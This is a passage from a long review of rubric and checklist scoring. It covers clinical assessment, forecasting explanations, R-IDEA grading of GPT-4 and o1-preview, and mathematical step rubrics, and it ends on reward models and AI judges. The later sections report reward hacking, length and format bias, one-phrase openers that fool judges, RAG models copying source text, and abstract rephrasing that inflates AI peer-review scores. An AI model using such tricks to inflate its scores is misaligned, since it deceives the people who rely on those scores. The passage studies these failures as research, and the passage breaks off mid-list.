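*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) included experts. Fifteen interns, 15 residents and 15 consultants in Denmark each made an ultrasound scan of the same healthy man's heart. An expert who didn't know who had made the recordings graded them with a checklist and an overall rating. Both methods separated all three groups. Median checklist scores were 110, 264 and 307 out of 440, and checklist scores correlated with level of expertise almost as strongly (0.74) as overall ratings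 did (0.76).

This is partly because national guidelines specify the images that a complete scan should contain, so an expert performing the scan has no reason to leave any out. The expert grader also scored the features of each image from 1 to 5, whereas an ordinary checklist would only record that the image was there. Consultants finished in 17 minutes, compared with 35 for interns, and their speed did not lower their scores.

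Two raters agreed much more closely on the checklist total (0.95) than on the overall rating (0.61), but agreement fell to 0.66 when Nielsen and colleagues averaged the checklist marks instead of adding them up. Much of the total's reliability may have come from the number of images the doctor recorded, which raters can hardly dispute, whereas the average depends more on how good they thought the images were.

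Other studies disagree about reliability. In simulated pediatric emergencies, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* found agreement above 0.9 for both checklists and global ratings. *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training* found poor agreement on checklists, 0.30 on whether an action was correct and 0.39 on whether it was timely. Judging correctness or timeliness takes more expertise than noticing that an action happened.

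Checklists have practical advantages too. In *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) note that checklists are easier for raters who don't know the task well, and that they give a step-by-step outline for feedback. Showing a student that they never asked about allergies tells them more about what to practise than an overall score of 3 out of 5. Across the studies the review pooled, two raters agreed about equally well with either method (0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for overall ratings), but overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next (0.80 against 0.69).

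The two methods also tend to rank students similarly. Mahmoud found a correlation of 0.86 among 71 final-year students in Riyadh. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, analysed 20 stations and found that the variation shared by the two scores ranged from 35% at a physical-examination station to 87% at one on managing a patient's treatment. These figures probably make the checklist look somewhat better than it is, because the same examiner gave both scores. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, avoided this problem by marking 39 students with checklists and a different 57 with a single overall rating per station. They found no difference in reliability, and each method correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test.

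On balance, the medical evidence shows that checklists work well as measures for trainees and for tasks with a fixed set of necessary steps, but are less trustworthy where skill includes knowing what to leave out.

### Torrance and "criteria compliance"

In all these comparisons, the checklist was a way of measuring students. It can also change what they do. Harry Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning*, studied assessment in British schools, colleges, workplaces and adult education, and concluded that "criteria compliance" was coming to replace learning. His argument can be set out like this:

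1. When the criteria are explicit, teachers coach students to meet them.
2. Coaching raises the students' marks.
3. Students can meet a criterion without acquiring the ability that it is supposed to indicate.
4. Marks can therefore rise while learning does not.

Torrance's research bears mostly on the first two steps. He found that clear criteria supported widespread coaching, practice and feedback aimed at raising achievement, and encouraged students to treat meeting the criteria as their whole aim. The argument could fail at the third step, which holds for some criteria and not others. A learner driver who can reverse into a parking space whenever the examiner asks has learned to park, but a medical student who says "that must be very hard for you" in every consultation may have learned only to repeat the phrase.

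An experiment by McIlroy and colleagues, which Mahmoud recounts, supports the third step in a clinical setting. Students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on experts' overall ratings than students who expected to be rated. The checklist group asked one closed question after another to gather information, while the other group asked more open questions and paid attention to their relationship with the patient. The experiment shows a short-term effect of expectations on how students behave in an examination, so it doesn't prove Torrance's larger claim about learning.

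Hiding the criteria may not solve the problem either, because students who don't know what counts have to guess, and may guess badly for reasons unrelated to ability. Torrance's argument is strongest against courses that teach only the criteria.

### Sadler on what a list leaves out

Royce Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes a different objection, which would apply even if students never saw the criteria. He considers work with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, and treats any list of criteria as a sample. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 items, but he once collected more than 50 and still had not found them all. Some criteria become relevant only when a marker sees a particular piece of work, and experts may be unable to put others into words. He adds that a weighted sum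 ignores how qualities combine. Six criteria make 15 pairs, any of which might matter more together than separately. He concludes that a fixed list with a fixed sum cannot give every piece of work the right grade, and that a longer list does not solve the problem.

Sadler also proposes that a list is sufficient if nobody can find outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but still isn't good. The 1999 checklists failed the first part of this test, since experienced physicians scored lower on them but examiners rated them higher. The six failed performances in Rwanda look like milder cases of the second problem.

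Both verdicts assume that the examiner's overall opinion is right, and Sadler admits that nothing independent can confirm it. He lists the known faults of overall judgments: markers get tired, drift towards leniency or severity, favour students they like, and mark an average essay down if it follows several good ones. In a long line of research, simple formulas have also matched or beaten expert judges, in some cases with equal or even random weights. Sadler answers that those formulas could be checked against an external outcome, such as a pathology result, while an essay grade cannot. That seems right for essays. The lack of an external check is less of an obstacle in surgery, where Regehr and colleagues had evaluations of the finished operations, or for a diagnosis that a later test confirms.

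He also exempts tasks whose criteria cover everything that matters, such as an engineering solution that has to be correct, efficient and robust. The Danish heart scans come close to this.

Human markers may already be correcting for the gaps in their lists. Sadler reports that teachers who disagree with the total often adjust the marks on individual criteria until the total matches their overall view. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two British universities to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many never used the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them afterwards to check or justify a grade. The markers' own judgment may therefore explain some of the respectable record of human rubric marking. A language-model judge that is given one criterion at a time, as in RubricHub, has less opportunity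 to make the same correction.

### Two predictions for language models

If checklists work on models as they did on doctors, then among models that never trained on a rubric, an answer that covers many relevant points but reaches the wrong conclusion should often outscore a short answer that reaches the right one. The effect should shrink when the rubric contains only criteria that bear on the decision. It could well be larger in models than in students, because a student who asks every question runs out of time, while a model can easily add another paragraph. Researchers can test this wherever the correct diagnosis is known, for instance by marking doctors and models on the same reasoning rubric. If rubric scores identify correct diagnoses equally well at every answer length, the prediction is wrong.

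If Torrance is right, a rubric score may follow skill quite closely in models that have never seen the criteria, as it did in Wood and Pugh's residents, and less closely once a model has been trained on them. Researchers can test this by measuring the correlation between score and skill before and after training. The correlation should weaken least for criteria like parallel parking, which a candidate can in practice satisfy only by being able to park.

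## How well does a reasoning score predict a correct answer?

Forecasting tournaments produce many judgments that come with reasons and later prove right or wrong, so researchers can use them to test whether better written reasoning goes with better answers. Entrants give probabilities for events such as a ceasefire or an election result, and many add a few sentences of explanation. The forecasters in the studies below did not know that a language model would later score their explanations, so they had no reason to write for the score.

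### Sixty patterns in 55,000 forecasts

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They kept each forecaster's first explanation for each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 explanations, about half of them 35 words or shorter.

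The researchers described 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected higher accuracy from forecasters who looked at how often similar events had happened, and lower accuracy from those who oversimplified a complex situation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then read each question, forecast, and explanation, and marked every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present), or 2 (clearly present).

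This is close to a rubric with presence-based and absence-based criteria, except in how the weights were set. Rubric writers usually choose weights by judgment. Karvetski and colleagues fitted theirs to the accuracy of some of the forecasts, then scored forecasts they had not used for fitting. A rubric with hand-picked weights would probably predict accuracy less well.

In December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, explaining that time was running out and Kim had not shown any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. To measure the accuracy of a single forecast, the researchers compared its Brier score with that of the crowd, defined as the median of the 11 forecasts before it. Suppose the crowd said 10%. If the talks do not resume, the crowd's Brier score is 0.01 and the forecaster's is 0.0004, so the forecaster does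 better by about 0.01. If the talks do resume, the scores are 0.81 and 0.96, so the forecaster does worse by 0.15.

They measured each forecaster's accuracy over a season by averaging their Brier scores across questions, after adjusting for how well others did on the same questions. They included only people who had explained at least ten forecasts.

The explanation score correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. For older text-analysis methods, which use tools like word lists and measures of complexity, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. Of the 36 patterns that clearly tracked forecasters' accuracy, 34 did so in the direction the researchers had predicted.

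### What correlations of 0.19 and 0.51 amount to

Suppose someone picks two forecasts at random and bets on the one with the better-scored explanation. The difference between the two scores and the difference between the two accuracies have the same correlation, $r$, as the scores and accuracies themselves. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the chance that the two differences point the same way is

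$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 50% with no correlation and 100% with a perfect one. A correlation of 0.19 gives 56%, which is only slightly better than chance, and 0.51 gives 67%. These figures are rough because Brier scores aren't normally distributed.

Luck explains much of the shortfall. An event with a true probability of 10% still happens one time in ten, and when it does, even the best possible forecast looks bad. In a comparison across seasons by Karvetski and colleagues, a forecaster's accuracy in the previous year also predicted the accuracy of single forecasts poorly, with a correlation of only 0.13, slightly below the 0.16 for the explanation score. Over a whole season, where luck mostly averages out, the correlations were 0.70 for past accuracy and 0.55 for the explanation score. Past accuracy is therefore the better guide for choosing between forecasters,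 but the explanation score is a decent substitute when they have no track record.

The larger correlation also reflects differences between people that have little to do with any particular explanation. Length is the clearest example. Forecasters who wrote more over a season were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), but the length of a single explanation barely predicted the accuracy of that forecast (a correlation within 0.01 of zero). Perhaps conscientious people write more and also check the news more often. The season measure also rewards updating, which a first explanation can reflect only indirectly. A rubric usually grades one answer at a time, so the smaller correlation is the closer comparison, although answers to medical or mathematical questions usually depend less on luck than forecasts do.

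The score was also much better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by explanation score and compared the groups' average accuracy. They then did the same for forecasters. The table gives the gain in accuracy from the lowest to the highest group within each third.

| | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (Brier score relative to the crowd) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
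| Forecasters (standard deviations) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A low score is therefore a useful warning, but the difference between a good and an excellent score means little for a single forecast. The researchers tried using the score to filter the first 30 forecasts on each question, keeping only the 10 or 20 with the best-scored explanations. The median of the selected forecasts was hardly better than the median of all 30, because most bad forecasts already have little effect on a median.

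The score was least informative for the top-scoring forecasts. If model answers behave the same way, that is a problem for training, because reinforcement learning and the selection of training examples for RubricHub both favour top-scoring answers.

### Human raters and long explanations

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the explanations from 1 to 5. They were supposed to judge how well each one applied a checklist of good forecasting practice, which the organisers had refined over four seasons. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the GPT-4o score on the same 5,190 explanations. Choosing the higher-scored of two forecasts would therefore pick the more accurate one about 52% of the time with the human ratings and 57% with the GPT-4o score. When forecasters were compared instead of single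 forecasts, the correlations were 0.40 for the human ratings and 0.50 for GPT-4o, but with only 141 people the difference could be chance.

Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.62 between the rating and the square root of the word count) but came with very slightly worse forecasts (−0.03). By the formula above, the longer of two explanations would get the higher rating about 71% of the time and belong to the more accurate forecast about 49% of the time. The checklist did not prevent this, although the raters were experienced forecasters who had already worked on the same questions.

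The raters broadly preferred the right things, such as concrete facts, and disliked gut feelings and oversimplification, but they were much worse at judging how much each thing mattered. When Karvetski and colleagues compared all the patterns at once, extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, yet it had almost no effect on the ratings. The weights that best explained the ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the weights that best explained accuracy. An expert who decides that one rubric criterion deserves 10 points and another 5 faces the same difficulty, usually without any outcomes to learn from.

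The comparison favors GPT-4o, however, because the human raters saw only the explanation, while GPT-4o also received the probability. A forecast of 2% is itself a sign of extreme confidence. The raters also could not check whether the explanation matched the forecast, which was the pattern with the largest positive weight. GPT-4o also benefited from the fitted weights.

The comparison is also open to doubt because GPT-4o's training data may well have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same weights to 42,809 explanations from a newer study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, long after the training data ended. The scores still correlated with accuracy, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. This time the human ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than GPT-4o's on single forecasts (0.19), but still worse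 on forecasters (0.33). The human raters in this study judged how helpful an explanation was for revising their own forecasts, which may be easier to assess than compliance with a checklist. Length was still the best single predictor of their ratings (0.53).

Human ratings can be a better guide than they were in the first tournament, but in both studies people gave long explanations too much credit.

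### GPT-4, o1-preview and the R-IDEA scale

R-IDEA is a 10-point medical scale for grading the reasoning in a doctor's notes. According to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*, it covers a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and an explanation of the alternatives. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* notes that researchers increasingly use R-IDEA to judge language models.

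Stephanie Cabral and colleagues in Boston compared GPT-4's reasoning with that of physicians in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024). They used 20 simulated cases, each presented in four stages, from the first complaint to the test results. According to the hospital's own account, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), 21 attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) and 18 residents worked through one case each. GPT-4 did all 20. At each stage, the physicians and GPT-4 had to list possible diagnoses and justify them.

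| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated chance of scoring 8 or more | 99% | 76% | 56% |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Dangerous diagnoses included | 67% | 50% | 67% |

GPT-4 had the best reasoning scores but also the most responses with reasoning mistakes, while the residents had the lowest scores and by far the fewest mistakes. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) adds that GPT-4, the residents and the attending physicians had similar diagnostic accuracy, and that GPT-4's error rate differed significantly from the residents' but not from the attending physicians'.

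The error rates are based on only 11 responses with mistakes from GPT-4, 10 from the attending physicians and 2 from the residents. Each doctor also wrote several responses about the same case, so two or three careless people could account for much of the difference between the groups of doctors. But the results still show that a nearly perfect R-IDEA score is compatible with mistakes in about one in seven responses.

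GPT-4's mistakes suggest how this can happen. *ChatGPT-4 is up to clinical reasoning* quotes four of them. Two came from the case of a 71-year-old patient with diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. GPT-4 called an ectopic pregnancy "extremely unlikely" but recommended further investigation before dismissing it, and it treated a trip to Texas as a possible source of a stomach infection. In the other two mistakes, it used symptoms of heart failure to judge whether a patient had had a heart attack, and it attributed a swollen neck vein to poor circulation in the legs.

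All four mistakes occur in the discussion of an alternative diagnosis, which the scale rewards. A response that discusses six alternatives has more chances to include a false statement than one that discusses two. For a wrestler with a sore knee, GPT-4 listed six possible conditions with a reason for each, while a doctor wrote that the information was too limited to narrow the list and named two broad categories. Four published examples are too few to prove that discussing more alternatives explains the error rate, but the study's data are public, so anyone could check whether higher-scoring responses contained more mistakes.

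*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested a later OpenAI model, o1-preview, on the same 20 cases. The model got a perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. Its first list of possible diagnoses typically included 92% of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss, but this was not significantly better than GPT-4 or either group of doctors. The much higher reasoning score came with no clear lead in the only measure of diagnosis that the researchers took from these cases, though with at most 18 responses per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

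Brodeur and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy on a different set of 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On these, o1-preview named the correct diagnosis first 52% of the time and included it somewhere in its list 78% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with its perfect R-IDEA scores in 98% of cases, because the journal publishes unusually hard cases, while the R-IDEA cases are teaching exercises about common complaints. To show how often perfect R-IDEA reasoning leads to a wrong diagnosis, a study would have to report the reasoning score and the diagnostic accuracy for the same responses.

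Comparisons between models give the scale more support. o1-preview had higher R-IDEA scores than GPT-4, and on 70 of the journal's cases it listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one more often (89% vs 73%). In a small rheumatology study, *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, a specially trained GPT-4 had the highest median R-IDEA score (8.5), followed by ordinary GPT-4 (7.5) and human residents (7.0). They ranked in the same order on diagnosis and on first-choice treatment.

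Such rankings provide some support for using a reasoning score to compare systems, but much weaker support for using it to grade individual answers. Three groups can rank in the same order by reasoning score and by accuracy even if, within each group, the reasoning score is unrelated to which diagnoses are right. In the Boston study, GPT-4 had higher reasoning scores than the doctors but was not more accurate.

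### Does a long list earn the points?

Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on five cases about what to do next for a patient. The model scored 89%. GPT-4 had scored 42%, and doctors without GPT-4 had scored 34%. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* by allenlimd, argues that the rubric mostly rewards long lists. One question offers 19 points across 22 items for investigating a patient's weight loss and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. An abdominal scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food.

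The letter gives an example from the journal's cases, where raters scored test plans 0, 1 or 2. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations. The raters gave this plan 1 point, for "helpful". A real patient would have had to undergo the biopsy, but raters using this scale cannot count that against the plan.

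The letter is convincing about the design of these scales, but less so about how much of the model's lead the design explains. GPT-4 is not a terse model, yet it scored less than half as much as o1-preview on the same rubric. If writing long lists were enough, GPT-4 should have been well ahead of the doctors too. The letter also says that o1-preview's advantage was small or absent on tests of focused judgment. On one of these tests, a set of six diagnostic cases, o1-preview's median score was 97% and that of doctors without GPT-4 was 74%. The estimated difference of 20 percentage points is not small, but it is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 0 to 41.

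The best evidence that o1's diagnoses were really better than physicians' comes from 76 emergency patients, for whom listing more diagnoses gave little advantage. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the researchers cut every list to five diagnoses and hid who had written it. When the patients first arrived, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two attending physicians. By the time the patients were admitted to a ward, o1's figure was 82% and the physicians' were 79% and 70%.

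The letter criticizes the management rubric and the scale for diagnosis lists, not R-IDEA. R-IDEA is capped at 10 points, so a longer list can't raise the score indefinitely. But a model that always writes a summary, a list and a reason for every item will get most of those points, while a busy doctor may leave out an explanation that seems obvious. Some of the difference between doctors' and models' scores is therefore probably due to how much they write down.

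### Correct steps and correct answers in mathematics

The link is considerably stronger in mathematics, where luck plays little part in the answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 solve each of about 16,000 problems several times, then write a rubric based on what separated the correct solutions from the wrong ones. The rubrics list recommended steps, pitfalls, and bonus items for clever approaches. For 100 solutions that a small model had written during training, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with whether the final answer was right.

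| Type of criterion | Met in correct solutions | Met in wrong solutions | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended step | 74.2% | 24.7% | 0.62 |
| Pitfall | 2.5% | 24.2% | −0.31 |
| Bonus | 12.5% | 0% | 0.28 |

Each of these correlations is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation for recommended steps is among the better results for any reasoning rubric, but this is partly because those steps can include the correct answer. GPT-5 knew the answer when it wrote the rubrics, and in both of the rubrics that Xie and colleagues print in full, the last recommended step states it. One problem asks for the value of an expression, and the third recommended step is to rearrange an equation and state that the value is 10, so a solution with a wrong answer can't meet that criterion.

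A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The rubrics have about 4.6 recommended steps per problem. Suppose one step in each rubric gives away the answer, so every correct solution meets it and no wrong solution does. Without that step, correct solutions would meet about 67% of the remaining steps and wrong ones about 32%. The gap would shrink from 50 percentage points to 35, which is still large.

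These solutions also came from a model already being trained on the rubrics, although its reward included a separate check of the final answer. So the result doesn't cleanly measure how well the score predicts a correct answer before a model is trained to raise the score.

Another of their experiments avoids that problem. Xie and colleagues took about 1,000 solutions from the small model before they trained it and had a judge mark each step as correct or incorrect, without a rubric:

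| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No incorrect step | 194 | 18 |
| At least one incorrect step | 194 | 591 |

When every step was correct, the answer was right 92% of the time. When at least one step was incorrect, it was still right 25% of the time. The correlation between having every step correct and getting the right answer is about 0.56. Only 3% of wrong answers followed steps that were all correct, but half of the right answers followed at least one incorrect step. Human annotators found a lower share, 38%, in the outcome-trained model described earlier, but the two figures come from different models and problems, and here a machine judged the steps.

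Solutions with sound steps but a wrong answer may be more common on harder problems. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, the same untrained model got 26 wrong, and the judge found no incorrect step in 4 of those 26. The sample is very small, and the judge may have missed an incorrect step in some of the 4.

Unlike graders of medical advice, the judge had the correct final answer in its instructions. It may have looked harder for mistakes when a solution's final answer was wrong. Without the correct answer, a judge's scores for the reasoning steps would probably be less closely linked to whether the final answer was right.

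### Why the link varies

Luck accounts for some of the difference between 0.19 for single forecasts and roughly 0.6 for mathematics. The choice of answers to compare matters too. A score that separates good answers from terrible ones may be little help with a set of answers that are all fairly good. If the relation between score and accuracy is a straight line, selecting answers by their score changes the correlation from $r$ to

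$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the full group. For a normal distribution, keeping only the top half reduces the spread to about 0.6 of what it was. A correlation of 0.51 then falls to 0.34, and the chance of picking the better of two forecasters falls from 67% to about 61%. In the tournament, the relation was not a straight line but flattened towards the top, so the real drop would be bigger.

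A correlation between rubric scores and correct answers measured on a mix of weak and strong models will overstate how well the rubric can separate the two best ones. This affects anyone who uses a rubric to choose between leading models.

The extreme case is a scale on which nearly every response gets full marks. Of o1-preview's 80 R-IDEA responses, 78 got a perfect score. Suppose that 60 of the 80 diagnoses were right and 20 wrong (invented figures), and that both imperfect scores went to wrong diagnoses, which is the best case for the scale. The correlation between score and correctness would still be only 0.28, and a perfect score would raise the chance of a right diagnosis from 75% to 77%. The scale may have been informative for residents, whose scores ranged from 4 to 9, but even for o1-preview, a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, it barely distinguishes one response from another.

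Written reasons may also have little to do with how someone reached the answer. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters leave out what they find hard to put into words, and that some make up their reasons afterwards. A forecaster who settles on 2% by instinct can write a respectable paragraph about past negotiations. A good score for that paragraph reflects the forecaster's knowledge and writing, but not the instinct that produced the number. The same applies to a model that recalls an answer and then writes out working that does not lead to it.

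The tournament offers some evidence that the explanations at least partly reflected how forecasters reasoned. The organisers gave randomly selected forecasters a course in probability, and those forecasters' explanations scored higher for statistical reasoning and the use of facts. The course may have changed how they thought about the questions, but it may also have taught them what a good explanation is supposed to contain.

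## What do reward models and AI judges mistake for quality?

A reward model learns from answers that people have marked as better or worse without recording why. It learns to reward whatever the better answers have in common. Longer answers tend to be better because people who know more usually have more to say, and length is far easier to detect than a false claim about a drug. The model therefore rewards extra words even when they add no knowledge. It can also give undeserved credit for formatting, the look of careful reasoning and overlap with a source document.

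In this example, a scorer rates six invented answers to one question using only their length. It fits a straight line to the original answers, which gives a 160-word answer a score of 6 and adds 0.04 for each word above 160 or subtracts 0.04 for each word below.

| Answer | Quality (out of 10) | Original words | Original score | Words after padding | Score after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
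| A | 3 | 80 | 2.8 | 240 | 9.2 |
| B | 4 | 140 | 5.2 | 240 | 9.2 |
| C | 5 | 120 | 4.4 | 220 | 8.4 |
| D | 6 | 200 | 7.6 | 200 | 7.6 |
| E | 8 | 180 | 6.8 | 180 | 6.8 |
| F | 10 | 240 | 9.2 | 240 | 9.2 |

Length and quality have a correlation of 0.90 in the original answers, so the scores track quality fairly well. Then the writers of A, B and C notice that long answers score well and pad theirs without improving them, which lowers the correlation to −0.30. The average score rises from 6.0 to 8.4 while average quality stays at 6.0, and the worst answer now ties with the best in score. Training a policy on such a scorer has the same effect, because training makes any padding that raises the score more probable.

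### Over-optimisation in old and new scorers

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a curve to this kind of drift, using a large reward model in place of human judges. According to the curve, a developer who optimises twice as far as the best stopping point loses all the improvement in that model's score, and the proxy score does not show the loss. *RAR^2* (2026) notes that later researchers reduced the problem by combining several reward models conservatively.

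Those reward models produced only a number, but many newer scorers are language models that write out a judgment first. Researchers have repeated the experiment with these newer scorers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policies learn creative writing from one judge while a separate "gold" judge rates the results. The paper cautions that measuring a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories is different from measuring it on the stories a policy writes as it changes. The scorer in the table above also looked good on the fixed set.

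In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3 models answered primary-school word problems and then judged their own answers without seeing the solutions. Over five rounds of training on those judgments, the judge's pass rate rose to about 90%, while accuracy against the real solutions stayed flat. In one setting, a 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 21% of the problems, and by the end of training the judge passed 91% of its wrong answers.

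A judge can inflate a model's pass rate only by passing wrong answers, so if a model is right 95% of the time, its pass rate can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. Consistent with this, the gap in the experiments was largest where accuracy was lowest. The problem is therefore less worrying for school arithmetic than for questions that good models still often get wrong.

### Length and formatting

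In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training with learned reward models. Judges have since diverged in how they treat length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judge models from four developers, partly on 375 pairs of answers built to isolate particular biases. On a scale where zero means no preference and positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise answers (−0.12).

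Developers therefore have to measure length bias for each judge, because deducting points for long answers would make the Gemini judges fairer and Claude Sonnet 4 less fair. Preferring the longer answer is also sometimes correct. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases.

Formatting had a larger effect. Most of the judges preferred text in markdown, with headings, bold type and bullet points, to plain prose. This style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, whereas the better-known bias towards the first or second answer was at most 0.04. Bullet points can help a reader follow instructions, but a judge that rewards them regardless of the content gives a policy an easy way to raise its score.

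Soumik's judges are models from 2025 or earlier, but Google still warned about the same preferences in its October 2026 guidance, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Google lists favouring longer answers and giving too much weight to grammar or formatting, and adds that judges may score answers from related models more highly.

Wording matters even when length and layout don't change much. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) tested AI reviewers by rephrasing the abstracts of scientific papers without changing the science. The strongest version of the attack raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash reviewing and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original verdict was to reject. Rewriting took about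 five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper, and the result was hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

### The look of reasoning

Some judges have accepted answers that contained no reasoning, only an introduction to it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that a response consisting only of an opener such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" could often get a judge to mark it correct, even though the judge had the right answer to compare it with.

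Plausible working can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small policy in training finishes a problem by adding 5, 8 and 28. It writes 31 instead of 41, and the judge, a model more than four times the policy's size, accepts the answer.

When a judge prefers an analysis with a more elaborate structure, it is harder to tell whether the judge is wrong, because the structure may have improved the content. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* describes a model that analysed 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, either in a single pass or through a series of prompts that told it, for instance, to find hidden assumptions and look for what was missing. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the structured version by 15.6% to 32.0%, and judges based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did too, by somewhat less.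 Four experts were split when they compared the versions without knowing which was which.

Four experts are too few to prove the judges wrong. But agreement among three judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models trained on similar text may have similar preferences.

### Copying from the source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds documents relevant to a question and a model answers from them. Developers often score the answers with a reference-free judge, which has no correct answer to compare them with. The judge checks, among other things, faithfulness, or whether the documents support what the answer states. An answer can pass this check without addressing the question. For example, if someone asks whether a drug shortens hospital stays and the model pastes in the paragraph on how the researchers recruited their patients, every statement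 in the reply is faithful to the source.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained RAG models on easily computed measures of word use in place of the judges' criteria, and the models learned to copy. On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research, the untrained models averaged 0.51 accuracy and the trained ones 0.21, below the 0.33 expected from random guessing. Nagori counted only answers that a model stated itself, so much of the drop probably comes from replies that never gave an answer.

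Other results support that reading. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). When a model stated its answer before copying, the copied text added clutter but didn't affect the answer. Repeating the question inside tags, a different trick, didn't reduce accuracy either. A model can therefore game a judge without much harm, depending on what the trick displaces.

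Nagori also tried a common remedy, a penalty for bad formatting, but it made the copying worse. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with only a cleaning step. The penalty was saturating, meaning it stopped growing beyond some point. One possible explanation is that once every answer in a group incurs the full penalty, the penalty no longer separates them. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so it would have only the reward for overlap left to learn from. A developer who added the penalty and didn't check the copy rate would have thought the problem was under control.

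Averaging the judge's scores could also have hidden the damage, because the average would have left out a large share of the heaviest copiers' answers. A widely used faithfulness metric from the RAGAS toolkit returned no score for 28% to 41% of those answers, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained models' answers to the same questions.

The copying appeared in three families of models. It also appeared with papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models were not reciting memorised text. But the models trained on stand-ins for the judge, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what training on the judge itself would do.

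### Does a rubric narrow the judge's attention?

The usual reply is that rubrics guard against these biases. A judge choosing the better of two replies may prefer the tidier one, but bullet points are less likely to sway it when it has to check whether a reply advises against ibuprofen. Gunjal and colleagues make this argument, and in their experiments every judge picked the better answer more often with a rubric than without one.

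Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested the idea on 1,147 harder pairs from existing collections. They kept a pair if it passed at least one of three filters:

- The instruction made several demands, some of them unstated.
- The worse answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had superior formatting or sounded more confident.
- The reasoning contained faults that a check of the final answer would miss.

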